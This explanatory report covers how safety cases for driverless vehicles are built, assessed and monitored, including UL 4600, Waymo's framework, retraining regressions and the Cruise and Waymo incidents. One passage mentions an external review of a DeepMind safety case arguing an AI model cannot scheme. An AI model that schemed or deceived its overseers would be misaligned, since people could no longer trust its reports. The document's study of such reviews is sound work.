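A perception error rate supports a safety case only if the team can show how errors lead to crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked this out for a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector running at ten frames a second:

1. Physics and simulation showed that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second break in braking would cause a crash. That is five frames.
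2. The tracking software keeps a car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames.
3. The detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of test frames. After adding a margin for sampling error, the researchers calculated that the chance of 14 or more misses in one approach was at most about one in 10,000.

They assumed one such approach every 500 metres and calculated a final risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which would allow a crash about every 5,000 km. This is a deliberately cautious upper limit, so the real rate could be much lower. An assessor should still always convert per-frame figures into risk per mile or per hour, because a tiny risk per frame can add up to frequent crashes.

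Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the calculated risk, though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them than in other scenes. The researchers had only 67 crowded test frames, so they had to add a large margin for error. Collecting more of these frames would therefore be the quickest way to strengthen the case.

The calculation also treats misses as independent of each other. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, the risk per approach would be about 11 times as high.

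Formal logic can expose some gaps in an argument. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) used theorem proving to check an argument about locating pedestrians and found that it needed additional claims.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), is a voluntary standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Its scope text calls for a safety case that covers the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety. The standard gives long lists of topics for the company to consider. It requires some specific documents, such as a hazard log, but lets the company choose its design process and most of its methods.

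According to UL, a company using UL 4600 must argue that its combination of analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests is good enough, both for the first vehicle and for each software update. The standard sets no performance criteria, pass/fail limits or benchmarks for road testing, according to The Robot Report. It also doesn't test whether a vehicle responds to a pedestrian in its way, as a test standard such as ISO 22737 does.

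This lets UL 4600 cover very different vehicles, but two shuttles with very different miss rates could both conform. The standard's scope clause, quoted in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

The topic lists in the first edition were written for light road vehicles, though many of the topics also apply to other ground vehicles. The maker of a sidewalk robot could use the lists but would have to add other hazards to them, such as blocking kerb ramps.

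### Waymo's published framework

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and Waymo divides the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into the car.

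For behavioural hazards, Waymo records which situations each test method covers. One method compares Waymo's automated driving system with a model of a human driver in conflicts that another road user starts. Waymo needs other methods for conflicts that its own car starts and for driving with a failed component. For each method, Waymo must justify the acceptance criterion and show that the evidence for meeting it is credible.

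Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of drawing them as a tree. Each table has a column for limitations and one for counter-arguments, where the team must explain why it rejected the alternatives.

This is one of the more useful documents a developer has published, but it is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can learn from it how Waymo organises its argument, but they can't check the argument itself. The paper also acknowledges that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

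### Patterns for cars that take instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions such as "overtake" and produce driving actions along with a written explanation. Accepting instructions creates a new hazard, because a passenger could tell the car to do something dangerous.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two templates for this part of a safety case, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both are needed, because a car that refused every instruction would meet the first requirement but could not make a trip. The researchers applied the templates to a research model called SimLingo in nine situations, including overtaking, reversing and changing lanes.

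The templates are a sensible start, but the example runs only in a simulator. The instruction "reverse" is dangerous if someone is behind the car, so the argument about instructions also relies on perception. SimLingo's main perception claim is only that it can process camera information "properly", and an assessor would need a measurable requirement instead of that word.

### Who judges the case

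Depending on where the shuttle will run, the judge may be a government authority or only the company itself.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can work for the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, last updated in 2021, explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical substance. The developer doesn't have to show the case to outsiders, and the assessment report covers conformity with the standard but not the contents of the case. A company could therefore truthfully claim conformity even if no outsider had read its safety case.

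Favarò and colleagues report that safety experts who didn't develop the test methods write Waymo's safety case. The people responsible for the methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice and an international standard, ISO 15026-2. They examined how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, not whether the cars are safe.

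An assessor who sees only a summary can check the reasoning but not the evidence. To judge the night-time branch, they would need to pick some test recordings themselves and check whether the labellers had overlooked anyone. Companies have a fair reason to keep their recordings and software confidential, but they could still publish their main claims, acceptance criteria and known gaps without giving away much that a competitor could use.

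### Auditors without a frame of reference

Even with full access, an assessor may not know what good AI development looks like. In March 2025 the UK and Germany told the UN vehicle forum that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing AI development, according to UNECE's *AI* (2025). Manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. The forum agreed to set up a working group on AI.

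The group has drafted a reference document on the risks at each stage of an AI system's life. An earlier catalogue, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists 23 risks and matches them to existing standards, including ISO/PAS 8800. The table gives shuttle examples for some of the risks in UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises the May draft.

| Stage | Risk in the draft | Example for the shuttle |
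|---|---|---|
| Specification | Poor definition of the intended use | Nobody decided whether the network must detect people lying on the road |
| Model and training | Behaviour that nobody can explain | A retrained network starts missing people with umbrellas, and engineers can't find out why |
| Data management | Conditions that differ from the data | The town replaces its street lights |
| Verification and validation | Too few situations tested | The night tests include no rain |
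| Operation | Limited detection of failures | The shuttle misses a pedestrian who jumps clear, and nobody finds out |

In June 2026 the group narrowed the use cases to driving functions. It told the forum that the draft wasn't finished and asked for another year (UNECE, *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, 2026). It has since begun restructuring the text. The formal document is due at the forum's June 2027 session, about five months after UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) should take effect, so authorities may have to judge the first R185 applications without it.

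The document is meant to offer guiding questions and examples of good practice. These could help an assessor notice that the shuttle's night tests include no rain, but the assessor would still have to decide how many rainy encounters are enough. In March 2026 Sweden's representative pointed out that the forum would eventually need to clarify how authorities should assess AI, according to UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026).

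### Paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

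In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety". The faults he listed were excessive length, obscure language, exercises done only for compliance, audits that looked only at process, and the assumption that the aircraft was already safe.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises similar criticisms by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson. One is that people whose job is to show that a shuttle is safe are prone to confirmation bias, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. In the procedure that Yu and colleagues propose, for example, the analyst searches the system's documents for evidence to support each claim at the bottom of the case, but there is no matching step to search for evidence against it.

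Leveson also argued that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who reviewed the paper, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway, and industries have often turned to safety cases after a disaster. The argument about confirmation bias is much stronger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases, accept it as a credible concern, though they reject the objection that companies write safety cases only at the end of development.

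One response is to have the team look for flaws in its own safety case. Safety engineers call a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate a "defeater". A defeater for the shuttle might be that the team ran every night test under new LED street lights, while half the route still has older, dimmer lamps. The team then has to collect more evidence, narrow the claim or record the doubt as unresolved. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, because engineers now describe them inconsistently, which makes them hard to review.

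Defeaters are useful, but a team under pressure can fill the forms with doubts it can easily answer. Assessors should therefore write down their own doubts before they read the developer's list.

Independent review can expose flaws in a safety case. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case for an AI model found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). But the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, so independence is not enough. A reviewer also needs the expertise and time to find problems, and the power to withhold approval.

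The most convincing reply is to attach a measurable indicator to each important claim, because measurements can show that the paperwork is wrong. The shuttle's team could count how often the lidar detects a pedestrian the camera network missed. If this happened once in 2,000 encounters, the claim of one miss in 10,000 would almost certainly be false, and the team would have to reopen the case. The count would omit any pedestrian both sensors missed, so the team should also investigate near misses and complaints.

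### Questions for an assessor

An assessor with limited time could start with these questions:

- Which assumption would do the most harm if it were false, and how did the company test it?
- Who had the job of finding reasons not to launch, and what did they find?
- What test result would have made the company delay?
- Did the software version now awaiting approval produce this evidence?
- Can I pick a pedestrian from the test data and follow the evidence from the raw recording to the top claim?

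Several signs suggest a weak case:

- It lists no known gaps, or every doubt has a neat answer.
- It uses words like "robust" and "rare" without numbers.
- It supports a claim about how the vehicle drives with evidence that the company followed a process.
- It multiplies the failure rates of several sensors without evidence that they fail independently.
- It uses daytime results to support a claim about night.
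- Nobody at the company can explain the whole argument without reading from the document.

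## After approval: monitoring, software updates and withdrawal

Once the shuttle between the railway station and the hospital is in service, its ordinary trips provide evidence for or against the claims in its safety case. The authority can use this evidence only if the company records the right events and reports them truthfully. In the best-known failures so far, warnings often came from outside the company, such as from fire crews or cameras on school buses.

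### What companies must report

UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) requires monitoring and a data recorder. The January 2026 draft also requires manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving. The forum's draft guidance of May 2026 adds thresholds for what counts as critical.

Small changes to that guidance can determine whether an event counts. In July 2026, experts revised its example of a vehicle that fails to reach a safe stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The example now covers an automated driving system (ADS) that doesn't respond as its safety case describes. They removed the provisions on where the vehicle stops and postponed the question of a stopped vehicle whose position contributes to a collision. Under this example, a shuttle that stopped as designed but blocked an ambulance entrance might not count as a failure.

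The US federal reporting rules cover crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies if the ADS was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company must report the crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. That period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, even an unverified news story. Many milder crashes go into a monthly report. A late or untruthful report can cost the company $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

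A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). NHTSA still gets this information, but outside researchers may be unable to tell whether an update caused a series of crashes.

Besides crash reports, California collects data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department can use the mileage to calculate rates, which the federal crash reports alone don't allow. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when its vehicle commits a moving violation. The state is phasing in some of these rules.

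| Event | NHTSA's crash order | California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle hits a pedestrian | Report within five days | Collision report |
| It passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone | No report | Police can issue a notice |
| It stalls at a dark traffic light | No report unless it contributes to a crash | Immobilisation data |
| It brakes hard for a shadow | No report unless it contributes to a crash | Hard-braking data |

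Near misses could give earlier warnings than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving study. Using the distance to the vehicle ahead to separate crashes from normal driving gave a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash would be rated more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But a driverless vehicle calculates such distances from its own perception, so it won't record a near miss with a pedestrian it doesn't detect.

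### When an update needs a new approval

Under the UN system, the manufacturer first judges whether a software update affects anything an authority has approved, using a process that UN Regulation No. 156 requires it to have. If the update does, the manufacturer must tell the authority, which can extend the existing approval or ask for more evidence.

Nobody has yet agreed how big a change to an ADS must be before this happens. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for the second phase of work on R185, with draft proposals due by January 2029. Authorities may therefore have to handle two years of updates without a common threshold.

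In the United States, there is no federal approval to renew. A company can release new driving software at any time, but it must file a recall if it finds a safety defect. The remedy is usually another software update.

Retraining is hard to treat as a small change because it can alter all of a network's adjustable values, including the many that it uses for every kind of object. Learning to detect one kind can therefore make the network worse at detecting another.

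Suppose the shuttle's network often misses people on electric scooters. The team adds several thousand images of scooter riders to the training data, retrains the network, and runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 test cases.

| Group | Test cases | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter riders | 500 | 40 | 10 |
| Adults on foot | 6,000 | 60 | 54 |
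| Cyclists | 2,000 | 20 | 22 |
| Children on foot | 1,000 | 10 | 18 |
| Wheelchair users | 500 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 135 | 113 |

The new version does better overall but misses almost twice as many children. To check whether this could be chance, the team can look only at the children for whom the two versions gave different results. Suppose the new version misses 12 whom the old one detected, and detects four whom the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split this bad or worse for the new one would occur only about 4% of the time. For wheelchair users, a split of six to two or worse would occur about 14% of the time, so the team can't tell from this test whether they are worse off.

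The team should test the update further with both groups before releasing it. But waiting leaves scooter riders at risk from the old version, so the shuttle should run more slowly until the team has a version that works for everyone.

A company can also release an update to a few vehicles first. Fifty vehicles driving 150 miles a day would cover 225,000 miles in 30 days. If none crashed, this would rule out only crash rates above one per 75,000 miles, which is more than three times the human rate in the insurance institute's study. A staged release can catch a badly broken update, but would probably miss one that makes the vehicles modestly worse at detecting children.

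Requiring full approval for every retraining would delay safety fixes, while auditing only the company's process, as the Netherlands has suggested, could let through an update that performs worse for children. It would be better for the authority to approve the tests and a limit for each group in advance. The company could then release any update that passed, but an update that failed a limit, changed the sensors or widened the operational design domain (ODD) would need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of medical AI agree some changes with it in advance.

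### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the software mistook the crash for a side impact, and it was designed to move out of the lane after one. The fault began in perception, and a planning rule made the consequences much worse. An assessor might have approved that rule, since moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor crash. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At a rate of one every 10 million miles, a 50,000-mile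 test would have had about a 0.5% chance of including such a crash.

Cruise then failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff tried to play the full video in meetings with officials but had internet problems and didn't mention the dragging aloud. California's DMV said it had seen only the video up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

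The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. These penalties were small compared with the billions General Motors had invested in Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

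### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, saying the car had stopped, then passed in front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off. Waymo replied that the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from there.

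The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo cars passing them illegally 19 times since the start of the school year. It said five of those passes happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads around schools when children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, although it had installed new software on them by 17 November. The company pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries but said its cars should behave better around buses. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

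The Atlanta car had stopped before going around the bus, which suggests a planning fault in addition to any perception problem. Waymo's excellent crash record couldn't reveal this fault because none of the reported passes had injured a child. A track test with a parked bus, repeated from several angles, might have revealed it. This is a good argument for the driving competence tests that NHTSA is developing.

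### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation helped cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and needed human assistance, which slowed emergency services, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it's safe to go. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo suspended the service until the next day and said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

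Such a backlog can build quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. Five agents can keep up, and ten leave a wide margin. If an outage makes each car ask three times an hour, 3,000 requests arrive in an hour, but ten agents can answer only 1,200. The other 1,800 are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the cars that sent them are probably stopped in junctions.

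This was mainly a failure of operations. Each car had a reasonable way to deal with a dark signal, but the service couldn't support all the cars at once. Tests of a single vehicle would never have shown that. An assessor should ask what happens when every vehicle needs help at the same time, and a company should have to show that its cars can clear a junction without help from an agent.

The California DMV's April 2026 rules, which the state had started drafting before the outage, address part of the problem. They require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. These requirements would not help much if the vehicles were already stuck.

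### Emergency scenes and roadworks

Fire crews had complained about robotaxis for years. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its work. State regulators still voted that month to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services.

In July 2026 the federal government told developers to stop their automated vehicles from interfering with first responders. The Department of Transportation said that an automated vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" (quoted in Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, planned to meet the companies and pointed out that emergency crews don't bring extra people to move driverless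 cars.

After the outage, Waymo said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. The training is useful, but it leaves some of the work to people who are busy with a fire. The fault may lie in perception if a car doesn't recognise a hose across the road, in planning if it recognises the hose and drives over it, or in operations if nobody answers the fire crew's call.

NHTSA's remedy is weak so far. On 31 July it asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency responders and roadworks. Comments are open until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

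Waymo responded more firmly to another recent problem. After its cars drove through construction zones at speed, it recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips, Claims Journal reports. Suspending freeway trips was a sensible precaution because the same mistake could do the most harm on freeways.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Waymo's 3,067 vehicles | Can correct the fault in every vehicle | The company usually designs and tests the fix |
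| Smaller fleet | Cruise, August 2023 | Fewer chances for a failure | Each vehicle is as dangerous as before |
| Limits on place, speed or weather | Waymo's own freeway suspension | Avoids a known hazard | Doesn't work if nobody knows what triggers the fault |
| Suspension of permits | Cruise, October 2023 | Stops driverless trips at once | Also stops trips that may be safer than human driving |
| Withdrawal of type approval | None yet under R185 | Stops further sales under that approval | May leave vehicles already sold on the road |

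In August 2023, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The pedestrian crash happened six weeks later. Reducing the fleet helps when too many cars need assistance at once, as in the outage, but it doesn't make each remaining car less likely to hit a pedestrian.

When a perception fault has a known trigger, the best first step is often to limit where, how fast or in what weather the vehicle can drive. If the shuttle's network fails to detect people in heavy rain, the authority can keep the shuttle in the depot in that weather and let it run at other times. California's new rules let the DMV impose such limits. A planning fault like Waymo's with school buses calls for a recall, preferably with an outside test of the new software, because Austin kept recording violations after Waymo's first fix.

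Withholding information justifies suspension even if the vehicles have a good crash record. Every milder remedy depends on the company to explain what went wrong and whether the fix works, and a regulator can't rely on that explanation if the company has left out the worst part of a crash.

The regulator must also decide when to lift a restriction. Rerunning the original failure isn't enough, as with Uber's simulation of its 2018 crash. Before allowing the shuttle to run in the rain again, the regulator should choose some new rainy scenes itself and check that the fix hasn't made anyone else harder to detect.
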